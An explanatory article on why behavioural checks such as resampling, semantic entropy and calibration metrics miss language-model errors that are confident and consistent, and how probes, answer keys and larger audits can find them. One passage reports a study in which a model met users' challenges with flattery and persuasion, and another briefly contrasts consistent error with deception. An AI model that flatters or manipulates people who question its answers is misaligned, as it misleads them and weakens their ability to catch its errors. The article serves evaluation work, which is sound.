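# Confident but consistently wrong models: why behavioural checks miss them and what evidence can find them

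## What it means for a model to be confidently and consistently wrong

A large language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, answers a question by producing text piece by piece. Each piece is a likely continuation of what came before, based on patterns the model learned from very large amounts of writing. Some of its wrong answers change from one attempt to the next, which gives anyone who asks twice a reason to doubt them. Others are the same every time and are worded as confidently as the right answers. An evaluator judging whether the model is fit for some use can read many of these repeated wrong answers without noticing a problem.

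In 2025, ChatGPT repeatedly gave users instructions for a feature that did not exist on Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that plays back. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Adrian Holovaty (2025) describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the site's error logs, which he checks for images that the scanner handled badly. The screenshots showed guitar music in ASCII tablature, a rough notation typed in ordinary characters, which the scanner could not read. PC Gamer repeats his estimate that around 5 to 10 of these images arrived each day for a month or two. He was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and saw that its answers included instructions to open a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it played. Soundslice had never advertised such a feature, according to 404 Media's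 *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, but the company eventually built the importer.

The advice was believable because Soundslice does play music back, and such a site might offer a tablature importer. Users who followed the advice found out it was wrong only when the upload failed, and the developers found out from their logs. The uploads came only from people who acted on the advice, so they don't show how many others asked ChatGPT the same thing and got a different answer. The case therefore shows that the error kept recurring, but not that it came up every time.

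The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" gives tighter evidence on that point. Researchers writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, gave several models snippets of the papers the phrase came from to complete. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not supply the phrase, but OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently did, and the error persisted in the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Reviewers and editors at several journals missed it too. Retraction Watch (2025), which reports on flawed research, found the phrase or a close variant in nearly two dozen articles. Investigators treat the phrase as a mark of paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers, so no one has shown how many of those articles took it from a language model.

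Better models may make this kind of miss more common. The May 2026 Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* argues that people who find a system right often enough may stop checking it. This is more a concern than a measured result, although the article cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who skipped validating AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Challenging the model may not help much. In a Harvard study that Axios describes, when consultants disputed answers they believed were wrong, the model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques.

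### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right. Measuring it requires an answer key, a set of correct answers obtained independently of the model.

Confidence is how sure the model appears to be. One reading comes from token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

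P(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 has a probability of about 0.94, the product of the three. Long answers get low products because they are long, so evaluators often use an average over the tokens or the lowest value instead. In a variant, evaluators show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of the token "True".

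Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how many answers have the same meaning. The evaluator can also ask the model how confident it is, and the model might answer 95%. The model generates that number as it does any other text, so it need not match the other measures. The measures can differ in ordinary cases. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris" gives neither wording a high token probability, even though its samples all have the same meaning.

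These readings still carry information. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested how well some of them predicted whether Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, could solve a given mathematics problem. They scored each predictor from 0 to 1, giving solvable and unsolvable problems equal weight. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 as a predictor, and agreement among five answers scored 0.78. Results like these are why people use confidence as a stand-in for correctness. But confidence reflects what the model's training has made likely, and the evaluator has to test how well it tracks the truth on each kind of question.

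A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is measured over groups of answers, so a model can get the overall rate right while misjudging many individual cases. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem itself or hand it to a stronger system. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, whereas attempting every problem would have been the right decision 81.8% of the time.

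### Random and consistent errors

A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats, with the same meaning, whenever it is asked the same question, whereas a random error varies between attempts. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a "self-consistent error" in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They compared the answer a model gives with randomness switched off to the answer key. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a moderate level of randomness. They counted the error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing, as judged by a test of mutual entailment.

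This rule is strict because a single different answer breaks it, so a model that gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten would usually not qualify. The label also depends on how many samples the evaluator draws and how random the sampling is.

Tan and colleagues then counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on one set of science questions and one of trivia. Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the bigger models' mistakes, which suggests that scale alone may not eliminate them. These models are well behind the leading systems of 2026, and it is unclear whether the pattern holds for newer ones. Tan and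 colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training text and biases from later supervised training as possibilities.

Consistency can also be defined more broadly, as how steadily a model applies a concept across related prompts. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures this and compares it with the model's vulnerability to a collection of known medical mistakes. Across 440 pairings of a model with a concept, more consistent models were more vulnerable, after controlling for their scores on medical benchmarks. The statistical support is weaker than 440 observations suggest, because most of the variation lies between models. Accounting for the relatedness of results from the same model raises the p-value from below one in a million to 0.036. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes were. The finding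 counts against treating consistency as a sign of reliability. It may help someone choose between models, but it gives no way to identify which of a model's answers are wrong.

### Error and deception

To lie, in the ordinary sense, is to say something you believe is false in order to mislead. Holovaty wrote that ChatGPT was "outright lying" to people, but nothing in the Soundslice case suggests that it believed its answer was false or aimed to mislead anyone. If its training had made the false answer the most likely continuation, that would explain what happened just as well.

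A model can be consistently wrong because of an error that originates wholly outside it. Smithsonian Magazine describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to computer screens, and planted the falsehood online. Chatbots went on to present the condition as real. A chatbot that repeats such a claim may be accurately reflecting its source material.

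The difference between deception and consistent error matters to an evaluator because it affects what evidence there is to find. A deceptive model's outputs may differ from what it represents internally, or its answers may change when its incentives do. A consistent error may produce neither sign, because the model need not know that it is wrong. "Know" is used loosely here to mean that something in the model's internal computation distinguishes the true answer from the false one. Researchers can look for this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Outputs alone may not be enough to tell the two cases apart, since a model that always concealed the right answer would produce the same outputs as one that never had it.

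### A running example

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and states 95% confidence in each answer. It gets 9,500 right and 500 wrong, and it gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated. The 500 errors are all on one kind of question that an evaluator might not think to score separately, such as one country's tax rules or drug doses for one age group.

On average this model is perfectly calibrated, because it states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, but it is always wrong on that one kind of question. This mismatch is called subgroup miscalibration, and an average over all questions hides it. Nobody could find it by looking for hesitation, since the model states the same confidence in its right and wrong answers and never changes its answers.

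Real systems also make random errors, their confidence varies from question to question, and the questions they consistently get wrong rarely fall into one neat class. The example leaves out these complications so that we can simply ask whether any proposed check would single out the 500.

### Pockets of errors and uniform shifts

The 500 wrong answers form a pocket, a group of cases on which the model is badly wrong while it does well elsewhere. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, includes an NBC News report of a real pocket. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to sort recruits' résumés. According to two unnamed officials, it flagged anyone with the word "officer" on a résumé as a law enforcement officer, including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. Presumably the tool classified former police officers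 correctly, in which case a spot check that happened to draw only their résumés would have found no errors.

A repeated error can be easier to spot across many cases than in any one of them. ProPublica asked experts to examine an AI tool that a software engineer had written for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The experts found that the model had valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands. A reviewer who saw one entry without the contract might accept the figure, but it would be hard to miss when repeated 1,100 times in one column. The experts also faulted the tool for using older, general-purpose models and for not analysing the full text of the contracts, so the case is weak evidence of how a current model would perform given the full text.

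A uniform shift is a small error in the same direction on every case. Suppose a hospital's model estimates each patient's risk of returning within a month, and every estimate is three percentage points too low. A patient whose true risk is 10% gets an estimate of 7%, and either outcome for that patient is consistent with both numbers. The model still ranks patients in the right order, and no group stands out because the error is the same for everyone. But over 10,000 patients with an average risk of 10%, the estimates imply 700 returns when the hospital should expect about 1,000. If the hospital offers extra care to everyone with an estimated risk of 10% or above, it misses patients whose true risk is at least 10% but below 13%.

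Pockets of error probably get more press coverage than their frequency alone would explain, because they supply absurd examples to print and a uniform shift never does. To find a pocket, an evaluator has to ask about the cases it covers, and a large sample of other cases will not help. A uniform shift appears in almost any large sample, provided that someone has the true outcomes to compare with the estimates.

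### The checks available to an evaluator

Most of the available checks are behavioural, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Of the seven below, only the last uses the model's internals. An evaluator can measure how well a check works by planting known mistakes and counting how many it detects.

1. Asking the same question many times shows whether the answers disagree.
2. Comparing stated confidence with known answers shows whether the model is right as often as its confidence implies.
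3. Choosing test questions deliberately, from areas where training is likely to have produced errors, gives a pocket some chance of appearing in the test at all.
4. Human or AI graders can judge answers for which no key exists, so long as they do not make the same mistake as the model.
5. Checking a model's answers against one another picks out sets of answers that cannot all be true.
6. Waiting for later events supplies correct answers that nobody had when the model gave its own.
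7. Reading the model's internal states may reveal a trace of the error that its outputs lack.

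## Asking the same question many times

The easiest check to run is resampling, which needs no answer key. An evaluator asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. This depends on the model choosing its tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so repeated answers are nearly identical. At higher temperatures it chooses less likely tokens more often.

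### Majority voting, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is the simplest version. The evaluator samples, say, eight answers to a mathematics problem, ignores the working and takes the most common final answer. The evaluator then uses the share of samples that match it as a measure of confidence. The idea is that a model's guesses should scatter when it does not know the answer and converge when it does. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counts majority voting among the most widely used ways of improving a model's performance after training.

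Counting matches works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two paragraphs almost never match word for word. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead checks an answer sentence by sentence. The evaluator samples several more answers to the same prompt. In one common version, a language model then judges whether each new answer supports each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is the share of new answers that don't support it. If only two of ten new answers support the sentence giving a birth year in a biography, that sentence scores 0.8 and the evaluator has a reason to look the date up.

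Semantic entropy gives one score to the whole set of answers. The evaluator samples several answers and groups them by meaning, usually with a smaller model that tests whether one answer entails another. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. The score is the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of the samples in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The score is zero when every sample has the same meaning, and it rises as the samples spread out.

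Suppose an evaluator asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Seven samples give Canberra in various wordings, two give Sydney and one gives Melbourne. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80. Ten different cities would give 2.30, the highest possible score for ten samples. Ten identical answers would score zero, whether they were all Canberra or all Sydney.

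Implementations differ in how they group and weight answers. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes one that groups answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, without an entailment test, and weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. Such choices can move an answer from one group to another, but they add no information about which group is right.

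Farquhar and colleagues, who presented semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024, claimed less for it than some of its users do. They set out to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model might well give a different one on the next attempt. They excluded cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned something false from its training data. Tan and colleagues note that the designers of several such detectors acknowledged this limit but did not measure it. The original work therefore can't be faulted because semantic entropy misses consistent errors, but it is a mistake to take a low score as evidence that an answer is right.

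### Two worlds with the same samples

A better formula would not remove this limit. Suppose someone asks a model for the deadline for a tax return, and all ten samples give 31 March. That may be the correct deadline, or the legislature may have moved it to 30 April after the model's training ended. The model is the same in either case, so it produces the same ten samples. Majority voting returns 31 March with full support, and semantic entropy is zero, whether or not the deadline has changed. The evaluator therefore cannot tell from the samples whether the answer is right.

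A score computed only from the samples can be written as s(x₁, …, xₖ), where the x's are the samples. The correct answer, y, does not appear in the expression, so changing y while keeping the samples fixed cannot change s. This holds for any function s and any number of samples. From ten million samples, an evaluator could learn almost exactly how likely the model is to give each answer, but not which answer is correct under tax law.

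*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT as functions of the model's output distribution alone. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gives five equivalent correct answers to one question and five equivalent wrong answers to another. Semantic entropy is zero in both cases. The same paper reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeats with the same meaning are wrong.

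Agreement among repeated answers predicts correctness in many tests, but researchers learned this by comparing agreement with an answer key on particular sets of questions. Anyone who relies on it elsewhere assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones. In the example from the previous section, an evaluator who knew only that unanimous answers are right 95% of the time would trust the 500 wrong ones as much as the rest.

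Resampling can still prove that a model has made an error, even without an answer key. If a question has a single right answer and two samples give incompatible answers, at least one of them must be wrong. Samples that agree could all be wrong in the same way, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

Statisticians have a formula that separates the two parts of the problem. Suppose the model estimates the tax due on some income, x is one of its answers, x̄ is the average of its answers and y is the correct amount. Then:

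average of (x − y)² = (x̄ − y)² + average of (x − x̄)²

The left side is the model's average squared error. The first term on the right is the square of its bias, which is how far its average answer is from the correct one. The last term is its variance, which measures how much its answers differ from one another. If three samples are 118, 120 and 122 and the correct amount is 100, the squared bias is 400 and the variance is about 2.7. An evaluator can calculate the variance from the samples alone, but needs the correct amount to calculate the squared bias, because y appears only in the bias term. If the correct amount were 120, the same samples would have the same variance but zero bias.

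In the running example, the model's answers never change, so variance and semantic entropy are zero for all 10,000 questions and the 500 errors are entirely bias. Even if the evaluator asked each question ten times and collected 100,000 answers, the scores would not help them choose which questions to check. If they had time to check 1,000, a random selection would find about 50 of the errors, the same number as without the repeated sampling.

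### How detectors do on consistent errors

Real models are less tidy than this, so the size of the blind spot needs to be measured. Tan and colleagues measured it in four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia), as in their count by model size. They again called an error consistent only if all 16 answers agreed, with the 15 extra samples drawn at temperature 0.5. For each model and dataset, they built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one mixing correct answers with consistent errors and the other with inconsistent errors.

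They scored each detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
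| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset, plus a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset, plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

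Semantic entropy detects inconsistent errors very well but does no better than guessing on consistent ones. Part of this drop follows from how Tan and colleagues chose the consistent errors: they selected cases where the samples agreed, then tested a detector that relies on disagreement. One would expect scores below 0.5 if the model words some of its right answers differently enough that they land in separate groups, which makes them look more suspect than the errors.

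The drops in the other rows are harder to explain, because those detectors don't measure agreement between samples. Average token probability also falls to about the level of guessing on several tests. Even the probes, which read the model's hidden states, lose about 0.10 on average when trained and tested on the same dataset, and about 0.14 when trained and tested on different ones. Consistent errors seem to resemble right answers more closely than other errors do, both in the model's hidden states and in its outputs. Still, the probes stay well above 0.5, so the hidden states hold some information that the samples lack.

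Adding a second model improved the detection of consistent errors in every test, and of inconsistent errors in all but one. The second model processes the first model's answer, a new probe uses the second model's hidden states, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' outputs. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on its own states scored 0.825. A probe on the states of the larger Llama 3.1 70B did better, at 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879. Using second models with only 3 billion parameters raised the combined score to between 0.836 and 0.845.

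The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. These results are compatible with the two-worlds argument, because a second model adds information that the first model's samples do not contain, and the probes were trained on questions with known answers.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested resampling on errors that were not selected for agreement. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Wrong answers had higher entropy, as expected, but the difference was small compared with the spread within each group, and the AUROC was only 0.58.

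*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers whose average token probability was at least 0.95. Within that range, agreement between samples scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, and more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten resamples. A measure based on how the model's probability is spread over every possible next token did somewhat better, at 0.686 and 0.732. If a model puts 98% of its probability on one answer, ten samples will all match about four times in five, but the probabilities will still show the other 2%. An evaluator with access to those probabilities can learn more from one answer than from checking whether ten agree. The two-worlds argument still applies, because the probabilities also describe only the model.

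Large models can give consistent answers that are often wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, an average of 89% of the samples agreed with the majority answer, but only 48% of the samples were correct. Agreement on a question correlated only weakly with whether the majority answer was right (rank correlation 0.20). Althoubi cautions that these figures come from runs that members of a graduate course submitted independently, without a record of the exact model version.

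### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that errors become more variable on long, difficult tasks. Better models may therefore still make inconsistent errors, even though these were the only errors that fell as models grew in Tan and colleagues' counts.

They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To measure this, they split each model's error into squared bias and variance and calculated the share due to variance, which they call error incoherence:

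error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means the model repeats its errors exactly, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from variation between attempts. For multiple-choice questions, an adapted formula compares probabilities over the options, and three ways of doing this gave the same general pattern.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, real software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about the model's attitude to things like being shut down. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they varied the worked examples in the prompt, taking three samples with each of ten sets. Their variance therefore includes the effect of changing the prompt, which Tan and colleagues kept fixed.

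On all these tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hard questions tend to take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. The longer samples were clearly more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same. A larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and it slightly reduced incoherence for most of the models.

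Larger models in the Qwen3 family were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues did the work in the summer of 2025, when the commercial models they tested were at the frontier. It is unclear whether their findings hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Questions in SciQ and TriviaQA mostly require a single fact and little reasoning, and Hägele and colleagues also found that errors on easy questions became more consistent as models grew. The results would truly conflict only if consistent errors also came to dominate on long tasks, which Tan and colleagues did not test.

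The studies also measure different things. Tan and colleagues count the questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way, while incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors on a set of long tasks, and 900 of them change from one attempt to the next. Its incoherence is high, but the other 100 errors are still consistent. High incoherence therefore doesn't rule out consistent errors.

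A later experiment complicates the picture. Qwen3 can run with its reasoning switched on or off, using the same weights (the model's learned parameters) in both modes. Althoubi used this to test what reasoning does to a model's errors without comparing two different models. He drew eight samples per problem from five benchmarks, at two model sizes, and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, that chance is

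C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

With five wrong samples, four giving 12 and one giving 15, C is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6.

Switching reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model's figure rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so the two modes fail on different problems, which could distort the comparison. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers, and the figure rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems. The study is a preprint by a single author and many of the comparisons are imprecise, but the pattern is very regular.

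So switching reasoning on made wrong answers more alike, while Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning made errors more variable. These findings can both be true because switching reasoning on is a different change from lengthening it. The measures also differ. If five of ten samples are right and the other five give the same wrong answer, C is 1 because the wrong answers are identical, but half of the squared error is variance because the samples are split between two answers. A resampling check would easily catch this case. It fails when the right answer stops appearing, and neither measure directly counts how often that happens.

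### What resampling is still good for

Resampling is a good way to find random errors, and voting can often correct them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several models on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Taking the majority of five samples raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. Voting fixed 18 of the roughly 28 errors in GPT-5's first answers, nearly two-thirds, and never turned a right answer into a wrong one. The paper treats the gain as negligible because it amounts to only 18 questions, but GPT-5 had few errors to fix.

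Voting helped much less on a separate test of 77 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking made seven errors between them in their first answers, and voting corrected one. The other six were the same in all five samples. Seven errors are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that models this strong still make errors that voting cannot correct.

Hägele and colleagues took 320 samples per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. Averaging more samples brings the result closer to the model's typical answer, which helps only if that answer is right.

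Agreement also helps in deciding which answers to check first when most errors are random. In Althoubi's comparisons of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, agreement had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.96. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' scores near 0.5, because Althoubi's figures cover all errors and theirs cover only the consistent ones. A detector can score well on average and still miss every error of one kind. If a resampling method scores 0.9, an evaluator should check how many of the errors in that test were consistent.

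More elaborate voting seems to add little. Althoubi tried giving more weight to samples that looked more confident, using seven methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote almost always picked the same answer as the majority vote.

The number of samples matters most for errors that are nearly consistent. If the model gives its usual wrong answer 90% of the time, the chance that k samples all match is 0.9ᵏ. That is 35% for ten samples and 4% for thirty, so an evaluator who stops at ten will see no disagreement for about a third of these errors. If the model repeats an error every time, all the samples will match no matter how many the evaluator takes.

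An evaluator with an answer key should usually use extra calls to ask new questions. Ten thousand calls can cover 10,000 questions once or 1,000 questions ten times, and the broader test is much more likely to include a pocket of consistent errors that nobody suspected.

### Higher temperatures and paraphrases

If a model keeps giving the same answer, an evaluator might raise the temperature until it gives another. Raising the temperature flattens the model's probabilities. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives 99% to one option and 1% to another at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the odds of 99 to 1 shrink to their square root, about 10 to 1, and the second option's probability rises to about 9%. The chance of seeing it at least once in ten samples rises from about 10% to about 62%.

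A higher temperature also lowers the probability of a right answer that starts at 99%, so it helps the evaluator only to the extent that the model's probabilities are less concentrated for its wrong answers than for its right ones. In this single-token case, it never changes which answer is most likely. It can make a small difference in the probabilities visible in a modest number of samples, but an evaluator who can read the probabilities directly does not need it.

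*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the agreement behind a wrong majority would appear if each sample were an independent draw from a fixed preference, such as a steady 80% chance of choosing one wrong option. It estimates each preference from separate runs of the same question. For GPT-4.1, fixed preferences accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with open-ended answers. For five models with publicly available weights, they accounted for nearly all of it. GPT-4.1 and the other models were sampled using different procedures, so the gap in results may not reflect a difference between the models.

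If a model's answers agree because of a fixed preference, taking more samples mostly measures that preference more precisely. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that sampling at a higher temperature adds little independent variation. They cite an argument that more varied prompts do not raise the limit on what majority voting can achieve, because the errors remain correlated.

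Paraphrasing can still help because it changes the input. If an answer changes when the wording does, the evaluator has found an error, or at least an answer that depends on something it should not. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice test is a simple version of this. In a control that Althoubi describes, Ding shuffled the options, and the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the earlier agreement had been about an option's position, not its content. An evaluator who keeps the options in the same order for every sample will miss this effect.

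Alansari and Luqman (2025) conclude in their survey of the field, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that these methods depend heavily on how varied the prompts are and still struggle with subtle factual errors. Paraphrasing and shuffling are probably a better use of extra samples than a higher temperature, since they can reveal a dependence on wording that rerunning one prompt cannot. But the two-worlds argument also applies to the full set of answers to the paraphrases. A model that learned the old tax deadline but not the new one can give 31 March however the evaluator phrases the question.

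## Comparing stated confidence with known answers

Resampling does not compare a model's answers with the correct ones. An evaluator with an answer key can do this by asking the model some questions, recording its answer and stated confidence for each, and checking whether it is right as often as its confidence implies. We assume for now that every answer in the key is correct.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

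To draw a reliability diagram, the evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. If a model is right on only 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, it is overconfident, and the point for those answers falls 30 percentage points below the diagonal.

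Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers fall in a bin with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other 400 in a bin with 70% confidence and 65% accuracy. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

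In the running example, where every answer has 95% confidence, the diagram has a single point, exactly on the diagonal, and the ECE is 0. But the model is overconfident by 95 points on the 500 tax questions and underconfident by 5 points on the other 9,500, which it always answers correctly. These gaps cancel out when all the questions are averaged together.

The choice of bins can hide errors in the same way. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 92% confidence and gets 97 right, and gives another 100 with 98% confidence and gets 93 right. Its confidence is off by five points in each set. An evaluator who puts all 200 answers in one bin finds an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 95%, and so measures no calibration error.

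Narrower bins would separate the two sets, but they contain fewer answers, so chance affects their measured accuracy more. If a model is right 95% of the time when it states 95% confidence, its measured accuracy will differ from 95% by about 3.6 points on average in a bin of 20 answers, and by about 0.4 points in a bin of 2,000. ECE counts every gap as positive, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling out.

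Wide bins therefore tend to make a model look better calibrated than it is, and sparsely filled bins make it look worse. Two ECE figures are hard to compare if they come from different bins or from samples of very different sizes. One remedy is to simulate a perfectly calibrated model. The evaluator keeps the stated confidences, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its stated confidence, and calculates the ECE, repeating the process many times. If the real model's ECE is within the range of the simulated ones, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

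### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins by scoring each answer separately. It is the average of (c − o)², where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zero is the best possible score. In the running example, each right answer adds (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025, and each wrong one adds (0.95 − 0)², or 0.9025. The average is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475.

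That looks excellent next to the 0.25 that a model would score by stating 50% every time. To see why it isn't, an evaluator can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Here k indexes the confidence levels the model states, c_k is the confidence at level k, a_k is the accuracy of the n_k answers at that level, and a is the overall accuracy. Reliability measures the calibration gap, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

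The model in the running example has a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.0475. Anyone who knew its overall accuracy could get the same score by writing "95%" next to every answer without reading it.

A second model makes the same 500 errors, but it states 100% confidence in 9,000 answers, all of them right, and 50% in the other 1,000, half of which are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is 0.0225 and its Brier score falls to 0.025. An evaluator with time to check 1,000 answers could find every error by checking the ones at 50%, but would find only about 50 errors by checking 1,000 of the first model's answers. Resolution helps an evaluator find errors, and a perfectly calibrated model can have zero resolution.

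Training can improve a model's ability to separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. Yang and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct choice between attempting a problem and handing it over. It chose correctly 87.8% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the version that closely matched its overall success rate.

### How many questions an audit needs

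Suppose an evaluator checks the answers to a random 200 of the 10,000 questions. They should expect about 10 errors, which matches the model's 95% confidence. Anything from 4 to 16 would be normal, so the model passes.

The list of errors is more useful here than the count. All ten or so concern the same country's tax rules, and an evaluator who reads them will probably notice. In a real audit, random errors would make the pattern harder to see. The pocket of consistent errors might also be much smaller than one question in twenty, and the audit could then miss it altogether.

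If a class of errors covers a share p of all questions, the chance that n random questions include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a class makes up 1 in 1,000 questions, an audit of 200 has an 82% chance of missing it. To cut that chance to 5%, the evaluator needs about 3/p questions, where p is the class's share of all questions, or roughly 3,000 here. Even then the class may appear only once, and a single wrong answer about tax looks like any other mistake. Seeing the class three times, which is enough to suggest a pattern, takes about twice as many questions.

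| Share of questions in the class | Questions for a 95% chance of seeing it once | For a 95% chance of seeing it three times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 125 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63,000 |

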